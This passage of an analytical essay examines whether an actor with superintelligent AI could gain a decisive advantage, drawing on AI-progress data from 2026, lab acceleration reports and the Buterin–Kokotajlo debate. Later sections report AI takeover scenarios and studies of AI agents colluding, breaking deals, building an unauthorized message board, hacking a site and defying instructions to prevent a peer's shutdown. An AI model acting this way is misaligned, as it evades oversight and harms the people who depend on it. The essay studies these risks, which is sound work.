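Barak and Edelman doubt this because the world is chaotic, meaning that small differences now lead to large, unpredictable differences later. A weather service with a supercomputer forecasts the next few days much better than a simple rule of thumb does. For a particular day several months ahead, it can do little better than the seasonal average, and a larger computer would not help much. Politics may be even harder to forecast because it involves many people trying to anticipate one another. A superintelligence might predict very well how a rival's defence minister will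 react to a threat tomorrow but predict poorly who will hold the job in five years.

Narayanan and Kapoor drew a testable prediction from a similar idea. They expect that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people using simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are close to the limit of how well it can be done. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on mastery of tools, not on biology, and that better AI will give human teams better tools.

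Long plans are also hard to learn. If each step of a plan has a 1% chance of going irreparably wrong, a plan with 100 steps will succeed about 37% of the time, and one with 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. An AI that learns by trial and error would almost never see the longer plan succeed, so it would have very little to learn from. A chess program avoids this problem by returning to the same position and trying another move, which is impossible in a real war.

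By 2022, this kind of training had worked well only in games and other simple settings. Béchard writes in *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* that GPT-4, a 2023 model, could work on its own for only a few minutes. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which shows that long chains of steps are a smaller obstacle than Barak and Edelman expected.

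Their main claim survives because they never defined a short-term task by the hours it takes. They count writing a program to a specification as short-term because anyone can test the result, whereas a ten-year foreign policy can't be tested before it is adopted. One of their readers pointed out that the distinction is not always so clear. The mathematician Richard Hamilton set out a route to proving the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman eventually used it to find a proof.

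### Do leaders need to be brilliant?

Barak and Edelman also used data on people. Dal Bó and colleagues had compared the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests with their later occupations. Some of the results were as follows:

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
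| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

The heads of large firms earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above average.

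The army's test could not have shown this even if it were true. Its scale runs from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so a perfect score is only two standard deviations above average. The heads of large firms score well below that ceiling, but their scores rise steadily with the size of the firm, as one would expect if cognitive skill helped people to run complicated organizations, or at least to be chosen to run them.

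The comparison with doctors may mostly reflect how people enter each profession. Medical schools select students by their grades, while company boards look for experience, contacts and a record of success. To measure how much intelligence helps a chief executive, we would have to compare the results of more and less intelligent executives at similar firms. The table is decent evidence that people can lead large organizations without being geniuses, but it provides very little evidence about an AI that could read every report its organization produces and think about all of them at once.

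### From autonomous AI to a person with an AI

Barak and Edelman were writing about AI that pursues its own goals against humanity, but part of their argument also applies to a person who controls an AI. A president could check an adviser's suggestion to sell a product at a loss, because it comes with a simple reason, gaining market share. But when a chess program sacrifices its queen, the only explanation may be an enormous tree of possible moves and replies. If a superintelligence recommended a ten-year strategy that was just as hard to explain, the president would have to follow it blindly, and so would the generals and ministers who carried it out. The president might trust an obedient AI that far, but the generals would have less reason to, particularly if the strategy began with what looked like a defeat.

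The argument is much weaker against a leader whose advantage lies in technology. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be most useful in engineering, science and hacking, and Aschenbrenner expects a leader to win through these same skills. In the Gulf War, the coalition had better technology and did not need a plan too subtle for the Iraqis to follow. Barak and Edelman conclude, more hopefully, that no single system will dominate, but they assume that all sides have advanced technology. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, likewise expects rivals to use AI for their own defence. Neither argument establishes what would happen if one side's engineers were years ahead.

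A leader might also manage without long-range plans, as Cortés did in Kokotajlo's account. Chaos does little harm to someone who plans a few weeks ahead and adjusts faster than the opposition. Another reader of Barak and Edelman objected that an AI needs only one strategy that works, so showing that most elaborate strategies fail does not rule out success. This is true, but rivals would notice many of the failed attempts, and an actor that tries to conquer the world and fails may not get a second chance.

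### Winning wars and governing people

The United States had more than half a million troops in Vietnam at the height of the war, controlled the air over the South, and rarely lost a large battle. It withdrew its forces in 1973, and North Vietnam captured Saigon two years later. In Afghanistan in 2001, American air strikes and local allies drove the Taliban out of Kabul in less than six weeks. The United States and its allies then spent almost twenty years building an Afghan government and security forces that had about 300,000 soldiers and police on paper. In August 2021 the Taliban took nearly all the provincial capitals, and then Kabul, in about ten days.

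The United States had enough firepower in both wars, but it could not reliably tell farmers from fighters, and too few people were willing to risk their lives for the governments it supported. Luke Drago argues more generally that people resist attempts to plan and monitor whole populations because they see that they are losing power. He adds that it helps them that so much local knowledge is hard for an outsider to collect.

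Rulers need help even when they face no rebellion. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep records and collect taxes, and enough people have to work and pay those taxes. The philosopher David Hume wrote in the 1740s that a sultan might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but still had to win over his guards. A company or president with a superintelligence would also have to win over their guards, as long as those guards were human.

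However, these wars are weaker evidence against world domination than they first appear. North Vietnam received weapons from the Soviet Union and China, and Taliban leaders found shelter in Pakistan. If an actor had already defeated every other great power, its opponents would have no such outside support, although the actor would first have to deal with those powers' nuclear weapons. The United States could also withdraw without endangering its survival, and its voters eventually wanted it to. Occupation has sometimes worked, too. After 1945 the Allies governed Germany and Japan, and rewrote Japan's constitution, with almost no armed resistance. Local officials helped them, and both populations were exhausted by a war that their own governments had started.

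Pimpale's test for a decisive advantage also requires much less than governing Afghanistan did. A dominant actor could halt its rivals' technology while leaving most villages alone. Unlike a guerrilla's rifles, a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city cannot be hidden. But if researchers found ways to build dangerous AI with much less computing power, the dominant actor would need inspectors or informers almost everywhere and would face the same problems as an occupying army.

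A superintelligence might solve those problems by replacing the people rulers depend on. The book *Liberty by Design* calls the protections that come from rulers needing human workers and officials "implicit guardrails", and predicts that automating the economy and the government will end them. AI could watch a population more closely than any secret police, robots could do the fighting, and a ruler who owned an automated economy would not need taxpayers. A ruler like Hume's sultan would no longer need to win over human guards. But the ruler would first need people to build the robots and install the surveillance, and those people could refuse.

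## How large a lead could be and how long it would last

A lead matters if the leader can turn it into dominance before rivals catch up or respond. Both sides of the debate can accept this condition because it leaves open how long each of these would take.

Suppose AI research runs at ten times today's pace and the leader is six months ahead. Its AI is then ahead of its rival's by five years of progress at today's pace. The leader's AI quickly designs a new missile defence, but the factories and equipment would take three years to build at today's speed. Unless production speeds up too, then for the last two and a half of those years the rival will have an AI as good as the one that designed the defence. To finish within six months, the leader would have to build at least six times as fast as people do now.

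The lead would still have some value if the leader missed that deadline. If the rival also needs three years to build a missile defence, it will finish six months after the leader and be vulnerable during those six months. But if the rival's AI instead finds a way to get missiles past the new defence, and those missiles take two years to build, they will be ready six months before the defence is.

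Hacking tools and propaganda need no factories, so a lead of a few weeks might be enough to use them. Anything that depends on new machines needs a much longer lead, or much faster production.

### The gaps in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored a record 174. The previous high was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI, the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress. About a week after Anthropic's release, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record.

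A five-point gap may not be real, because Epoch's 90% range for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, runs from about 159 to 166.

The record has also changed hands often. Thirteen models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026: ten from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. Google lost its first record after 16 days and its second after 23.

Chinese companies are a few months behind American ones. The table shows the lag for four Chinese models, each measured from the release of the first American model with an equal or higher score from Epoch.

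| Chinese model | Released | Score | First American model to reach that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

The lag shows no steady trend. But the American record rose by more than 11 points between June and November 2026, so Chinese companies would have had to improve unusually fast to stay only four months behind.

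The gap between closed and open models is similar. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed ones by some months. American companies have been less willing to release their best models. OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025 that scored nine points below GPT-5, which it released two days later and kept closed.

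All of these gaps are far shorter than any likely programme of building factories.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these scores are for released models. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

Public scores can hide a large lead if companies wait different lengths of time before releasing their models. Suppose one company releases its models two months after finishing them and another waits eight months. If both release a model on the same day and the scores tie, the second company is about six months ahead. A company may also look far ahead only because it released its best model sooner.

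Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's internal models rule out the view that there had been one jump, in the spring, and no lasting change of pace. Someone looking only at the company's public models in early November could still have defended that view. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders can. Two companies with equally good models may therefore get very different amounts of work out of them.

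### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

A gap of a few months could still grow if the leader's AI does more and more of the leader's research. The most detailed evidence about this comes from Anthropic, which let METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier AI, examine its internal data. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the review and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, and it tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

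The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The tests mostly have clear right answers, unlike much real work.

Outsiders also cannot check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of what METR's team had found most informative. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the document, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR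 thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already passed the company's early-warning threshold.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI effort for every human working day. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention, and OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these figures.

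By October the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, twice the share in March. Their abilities were very uneven (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. It credited the unusually good results of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors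 was a major factor in recent gains.

The companies measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. The amount of code written is the least informative measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, reports that each engineer was contributing eight times as much code as before, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

If Anthropic alone had doubled its pace for a year, it would have gained a year's progress on everyone else, or 14 points on Epoch's index. Its public models show no such lead over OpenAI's. The public scores suggest instead that both companies sped up:

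| Company | Best score in late 2024 | Best score in early October 2025 | Best score in November 2026 | Points per year, first period | Points per year, second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 134 | 147 | 174 | about 13 | about 24 |
| OpenAI | 143 | 150 | about 174 | about 9 | about 21 |

These rates depend heavily on the choice of starting and ending models, and they cannot show what caused the change. But a speed-up shared by all the top companies does not lengthen anyone's lead in calendar time.

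Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, could also explain faster progress without AI doing research. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, apparently because of these models. Companies introduced them in late 2024, so they explain the acceleration around that time better than the one METR measured after October 2025.

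The forecasters at Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project were surprised by METR's estimate and quickly changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress is 1.7 times as fast with AI as it would be without it. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a speedup this large less than a 4% chance by November. Unless companies deliberately slow down, they now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

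Most of the methods Lifland and colleagues used gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. The methods are not independent, since several assume that recent trends or companies' reports about themselves are right, and the METR report influenced the forecasters more than anything else. The group's views have also moved in the other direction. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at only about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

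AI probably now speeds up research at some leading companies, but the evidence for a doubling of research speed is largely not public. This uncertainty may not shrink soon, because the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

### Whether computing power would stop an intelligence explosion

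AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas on actual models. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person may still have to wait for its experiments to finish. People disagree about how much this would slow an intelligence explosion.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study, sets out a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In the model, an AI's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If capability grows twice as fast while computing power grows at its old rate, the methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

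Better methods require researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. With the same computing power, doubling that speed would take four times as much work from researchers. Discoveries also get harder as people use up the easy ones. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates that if AI has really doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must already be making the company's researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12, but such self-reports are often too high, so they only weakly support Cotra's estimate.

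In this model, limited computing power slows progress but never stops it. The result changes if more thinking cannot replace experiments. Suppose half the time for each discovery is spent on thinking and programming, and half on waiting for experiments to run. Faster thinking can remove the first half but not the second, so the rate of progress can at most double.

| Researchers' output | Speed of discovery in Cotra's model | Speed if half the time is spent waiting for experiments |
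|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 10× | 3.2× | 1.8× |
| 100× | 10× | 2.0× |
| 1,000× | 32× | 2.0× |

If waiting took up only a quarter of the time, the limit would be four times the old speed instead of two. The dispute is largely about which column is closer to the truth.

People who expect an explosion answer that better researchers waste fewer experiments because they choose more promising ideas, catch programming errors before a run starts, and learn more from small tests. Forecasters call the skill of choosing well "research taste", and the AI Futures Project's main model gives it a large role. A superintelligence might need one experiment where people need fifty, which would also shorten the wait. But researchers can discover some things only by training a large model, and running millions of AI researchers uses chips that could otherwise run experiments.

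OpenAI's experience suggests that computing power is scarce. The company calls it a "gating factor" that may become more important as AI removes other obstacles. In August, new security rules limited work on its most capable models, and the computing power that researchers used for them fell by 59% in a week. Other projects took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

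METR, on the other hand, saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. METR's staff saw the data, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. The finding also falls well short of showing that acceleration would continue all the way to superintelligence. For that to happen, each improvement in AI would have to speed up research enough to more than offset the added difficulty of finding the next one. Nobody has shown that software alone can sustain this, but if it can, a simple model by Tom Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues cite, predicts superintelligence in about a year.

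A shortage of computing power would slow those with the fewest chips the most, so it would not necessarily help the followers, even though it would slow everyone. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's large clusters of AI chips, and China had 15%. Segal expects that middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union will never catch up if advanced AI can improve itself and keeps needing enormous amounts of energy, money and computing power. American export controls on chips are partly meant to keep China behind as well.

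### How rivals catch up

Rivals can shorten a lead by working faster and by learning from the leader. The easiest way to learn is to read what the leader publishes. Leading companies used to describe their methods in detail, and some Chinese ones still do. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which shows that rivals can now learn less from what one of the leaders publishes.

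Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. All seven founders of Anthropic had worked at OpenAI, and the company they started in 2021 now competes with OpenAI for first place. These researchers know which ideas failed and how to fix a training run that goes wrong. Much of this is the tacit knowledge that Lee thought would keep power spread out.

A rival can also ask the leader's AI a large number of questions and train its own model to produce similar answers, a method called distillation. DeepSeek demonstrated the method openly in January 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples prepared with its own models to make smaller models from Alibaba and Meta much better at mathematics. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so it works only on models that a company has released or that someone has stolen.

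Rivals can sometimes catch up after learning only that something is possible. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and kept the training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which scored higher than OpenAI's first model on Epoch's index, and published its own method.

Kokotajlo argues that these channels will narrow once AIs replace human researchers. An AI doing research cannot resign and join a competitor, and it cannot discuss its work at conferences unless its owner lets it. If the leader keeps its best model internal, outsiders cannot distil it. Rivals may not learn which new ideas work. The leader's progress would then depend much more on its own research, just as its AI was speeding that research up. After staying at a few months for years, the lead might begin to grow.

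This is a strong argument about staff moves, publication and distillation, but people still set OpenAI's research priorities and steer most code changes at Google DeepMind. Even a company that dismissed its researchers would need people to supervise the AI, run the data centres and decide what to do with the results, and any of them could tell others what they had seen.

Theft may become more valuable as the other channels close. Most of what an AI that does research knows is in its weights, which are computer files, whereas a spy would have to collect the knowledge of a thousand human researchers from many people. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights too. The recipe would let China train a similar model after some delay, while the weights would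 give it the model at once. Better security could change this if companies installed it before the theft.

A rival that steals a copy of the leader's AI but has fewer chips would soon fall behind again, and would have to steal again to keep up. Suppose that both have the same AI just after the theft, that the leader has five times as many chips, and that progress is proportional to computing power. If AI research runs at ten times today's pace for the leader, then over the next six months the leader makes as much progress as would take five years at today's pace, while the thief makes one year's worth.

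The United States has roughly five times as much computing power as China, but no single American company owns all of it. A company with a fifth of it would have about as much as the whole of China. If the Chinese government pooled its companies' chips to run the stolen model, it could keep pace with that company from then on.

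## Whether rival AI systems could hold off a stronger one

Rivals who never catch up might still be able to defend themselves, because protecting a city may be easier than conquering it. Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, argues this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), which disputes the ending of the scenario by Kokotajlo's group but mostly not its dates.

In that ending, a disobedient AI called Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers but barely improves everyone else's defences, even though it also implies cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn the world's forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors,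 lamps and filters by then.

### Defences against disease, intrusion and persuasion

Buterin gives the most detail about airborne disease. A person with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, that tests with immediate results, so people know to stay at home, could cut it threefold, and that even a crude boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, so each person with measles would infect fewer than one other on average and the outbreak would die out.

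Multiplying the effects of the three defences works only if nearly everyone has all three and the effects don't overlap. An attacker could also design a disease to get around the defences it knew about. But Buterin's argument doesn't depend on stopping every infection, because he argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an attacker who is already powerful and has a lot to lose.

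He expects software developers to defend against intrusion by using good AI to find nearly all the dangerous flaws in a program before they release it, although an attacker who had such an AI first would find many. He wants people to guard against persuasion with an AI of their own that checks what they read and is only slightly less capable than the manipulator's. Protecting politicians, officials and some company staff might be enough for the few years that matter most.

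Buterin says his defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security, and the attacker must not control all of them. The attacker must be unable to disable every country's defences at once by hacking. The attacker must also not control information so completely that nobody tries to build defences.

### If a person gives the orders

Most of the argument still holds if Consensus-1 obeys a person. Filters remove a virus from the air no matter who released it. Deterrence might even work better, because enemies can retaliate against a human attacker, their family or their country. However, someone who wants to rule the world has little reason to release a disease that would kill everyone. They would more likely protect their own side and threaten everyone else, or conquer with machines. Buterin's most detailed defence is therefore less useful against an attempt to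 rule the world than against one to exterminate humanity.

If every AI does what its owner wants, defenders can trust their own systems, which also removes one of the main objections to Buterin's reply. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, points out that nobody in the race ending learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the defenders have no AI they can trust. He expects that a company would fall more than three months behind if it made its AI trustworthy.

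In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski noted that AIs would be designing the defences, and that a coalition of the best AIs could fail to produce whichever defence would stop them, or produce a poor one. A human attacker, such as the owner of a leading AI company, could deliberately do the same to the company's customers. Tom Davidson, whose model of an intelligence explosion Lifland and colleagues cite, suggested asking the AI for the 50 most promising defences and having human experts draw up their own list. If the experts listed a good defence that the AI had left out, that would be a reason to suspect the AI.

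Kokotajlo doubted that this would work, and drew a comparison with a company run by people. He wrote that outside experts could list the ten best ways for OpenAI to avoid gaining unaccountable power and quite possibly find that it was doing none of them, yet nobody would treat this as proof of bad intent. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought OpenAI would respond to pressure from the US government and most of civil society, but not to pressure from only a few non-profits. Countries that buy their defences from the leader would need to apply the stronger kind of pressure or find another supplier.

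### Six months of thinking and years of building

Kokotajlo accepts that a friendly AI and a technology company could block any particular attack if they prepared carefully. He still thinks a six-month lead is probably too big to defend against. The stronger AI might find a strategy that the defenders hadn't thought of, or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout the intelligence explosion.

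He doesn't expect them to last that long, though. He imagines the leading companies spending 2028 absorbing their competitors, partnering with them or driving them out of business. He also distinguishes surviving an attack from winning a war. Even if France's power grid resisted every intrusion, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built in the United States and China.

Davidson replied that a six-month delay seems fine, because rolling out physical infrastructure on a large scale takes years. He added that Buterin's argument is a reason to oppose merging all the AI projects into one.

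Kokotajlo mainly compares what the two sides can think of, while Davidson mainly compares what they can build. Suppose two countries with equal factories each need three years to build a robot army, and one starts six months after the other. When the leader finishes, the follower has five sixths of an army, which may well be enough to defend itself. France would do much worse than the follower, but mostly because its economy is far smaller than those of the other two countries combined.

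Davidson's reply is weaker if the growth rate keeps rising. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that exponential growth preserves the ratio of power between competitors, while faster-than-exponential growth widens it. Suppose two economies follow the same path, with one six months ahead. The first doubling takes a year, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Twelve months into its growth, the leader is 1.4 times as large as the other economy. It is twice as large after 18 months and nearly five times as large after 22 and a half. Factories could not speed up like this for long, but Buterin worried more about a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100, which might let its discoverer take over everything.

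Slow construction also delays the defenders, and how much this matters depends on the attack:

| Attack | What the attacker must build | What the defenders must build | Who benefits if building is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered disease | A laboratory | Filters and sensors in millions of buildings | The attacker |
| Hacking or persuasion | Mostly software | Mostly software, which people must agree to use | Neither side clearly |
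| Robot army | Mines, power stations and factories | A comparable army, or an alliance that has one | The defenders, if they start soon after |

Davidson's argument is therefore strongest for robot armies and weakest for disease. Defenders could make up for the weakness against disease by starting early, because installing air filters doesn't require a superintelligence. Yudkowsky doubted that they would. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged, and noted that even Covid-19 had not led to massive investment in defences. Buterin admits that many of his countermeasures may look unrealistic on a short timeline, but he thinks the same AI progress that creates the danger would make them easier to deploy.

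### Which rivals would count

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a scenario showing how the defenders would succeed. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's own group, the AI Futures Project, published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario with much closer rivals. The leading company, OpenBrain, has two American competitors only one month behind. In less than a year, the close race among the three companies becomes a contest between the United States and China. The two competitors merge in October 2027, and in November the president forces OpenBrain to sell most of its computing power to the merged company because China has pulled ahead.

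This is a story, so it is weak evidence about what would happen. Steven, who wrote it, was surprised that it ended much like one of the endings of *AI 2027* and wasn't sure whether this reflected reality or only his own lack of imagination. But the story shows why a small gap today doesn't guarantee several competitors later, because the case for combining domestic rivals gets stronger as a foreign rival looks more frightening.

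Several companies near the frontier may be under the authority of the same government. A company's American competitors could help to stop it from dominating the world, but if the US government tried to do so, it might be directing all of them, and opposition would have to come from China or elsewhere. Countries without their own frontier AI are in a worse position. Segal warns that weaker states could lose access to data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation, which would be disastrous if they relied on those models for defence.

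In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States offers to divide 15% of its AI computing power among other countries that allow inspections of their data centres. More than a dozen refuse, partly because they would still depend on the Americans. Buterin similarly fears that governments will "get lazy" and all rely on one contractor, Palantir, for security. He would rather they combined local and open-source technology. In a later essay, reported in ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies*, he recommends building products that work with a dominant company's systems whether or not the company agrees.

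A rival AI could work out exactly how to stop an attack and still be unable to do it if nobody gives it drones, factories or access to the police. Finnveden doubts that AI systems run by American police forces could match those of the national military. He suggests that the military could buy AI from several companies, so that different units use different systems. This would help guard against a supplier that tried to seize power, but much less against the commander-in-chief, whose orders all the systems might obey.

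### Whether rivals would make a deal

Even well-armed rival AI systems offer no protection if they join the leader. Finnveden argues that several disobedient superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they won. Davidson asks why none of them would side with people instead, since a single defector could expose the others. Another participant suggests that an AI expecting a third of the spoils from a three-way conspiracy might prefer to help humanity in return for 80%. Finnveden thinks people are unlikely to offer close to that much.

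If the AIs are obedient, their owners would make the deals. If the leader feared a coalition against it, it could offer the second-strongest country a third of the world to stay out. But the leader could break its promise once everyone else had lost, as the Spanish did with the Tlaxcalans. Davidson observes that conspirators against the legal order cannot back their promises with courts and contracts, as other people can. This makes a conspiracy harder to hold together, whether its members are AIs or human leaders.

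In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the AIs avoid the problem by designing a new AI to enforce their bargain and running it on most of the world's AI chips. Manufacturing enough suitable chips takes them nearly a year. Two governments could try the same if both trusted the new system. The result would be close to Bostrom's singleton, although no single country would have imposed it.

Tests of current models show that AIs from competing companies make deals with one another. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines on a simulated San Francisco street for a year and let them email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models began coordinating prices, and that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.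 According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, the winner, Claude Opus 5, also broke agreements with its rivals. The models had little to lose by cheating, so the test is a poor guide to alliances between nuclear powers. Still, the deals broke down for the reason Davidson gives, which is that nobody could enforce them.

Other experiments suggest that AIs sometimes cooperate against their instructions. *Colosseum* (2026) found that giving two ordinary agents a secret channel changed their actions and messages, although nobody had told them to collude. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of 16 copies of the same model and found that a rule against sharing answers reduced collusion in 8 of 14 models but did not prevent it. In at least one serious case outside the laboratory, internal agents all belonging to one company,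 OpenAI, set up an unauthorized message board, helped one another and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues found that all eight models they tested, from American and Chinese developers, sometimes broke their instructions to prevent the shutdown of an AI they had merely worked with. This would matter if a government used one company's AI to inspect another's. But *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found that they were about as protective of a human colleague who might be fired. The models seem lenient towards colleagues in general, which makes them unreliable inspectors but doesn't suggest that AIs are loyal to one another as a group.

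### Similar training and shared blind spots

Rivals could also fail together without any agreement. Demski argued that even thousands of AI companies would train their systems with similar methods on similar data. Five countries might each use a different AI to watch for attacks, with each AI missing 20% of them. All five would miss the same attack about once in 3,000 attempts if their mistakes were independent, but one time in five if they always made the same mistakes.

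*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, especially when they come from the same company or share a design. More accurate models shared more errors even after controlling for company and design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, after correcting for the agreement expected from their accuracy. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

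*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. This probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. For example, two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

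Shared blind spots would not always favour the attacker, whose AI might have them too. They are most dangerous if the leader is far enough ahead to see a weakness that all the followers miss. Five defenders would then be little better than one. None of these studies tested superintelligent systems, but the trend they found weakens the case for relying on a variety of AIs.

### Protecting everyone or policing attackers

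Buterin wants more defences that "armor the sheep" and fewer that "hunt down all the wolves". Clean air, for example, protects people without anyone having to identify the attacker, and it doesn't make others feel threatened. Someone would have to control a system of universal surveillance, and a powerful AI could turn it against the people it was meant to protect.

Kokotajlo agrees that protecting potential victims is better where it's possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't dress everyone in body armour. Protection can work, at least in part, against airborne disease, flawed software and some kinds of manipulation, but not against robot armies, which air filters and secure software can't stop. Buterin admits that his disease defences don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary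 biological molecules), but he thinks neither would give an attacker a sudden, complete victory.

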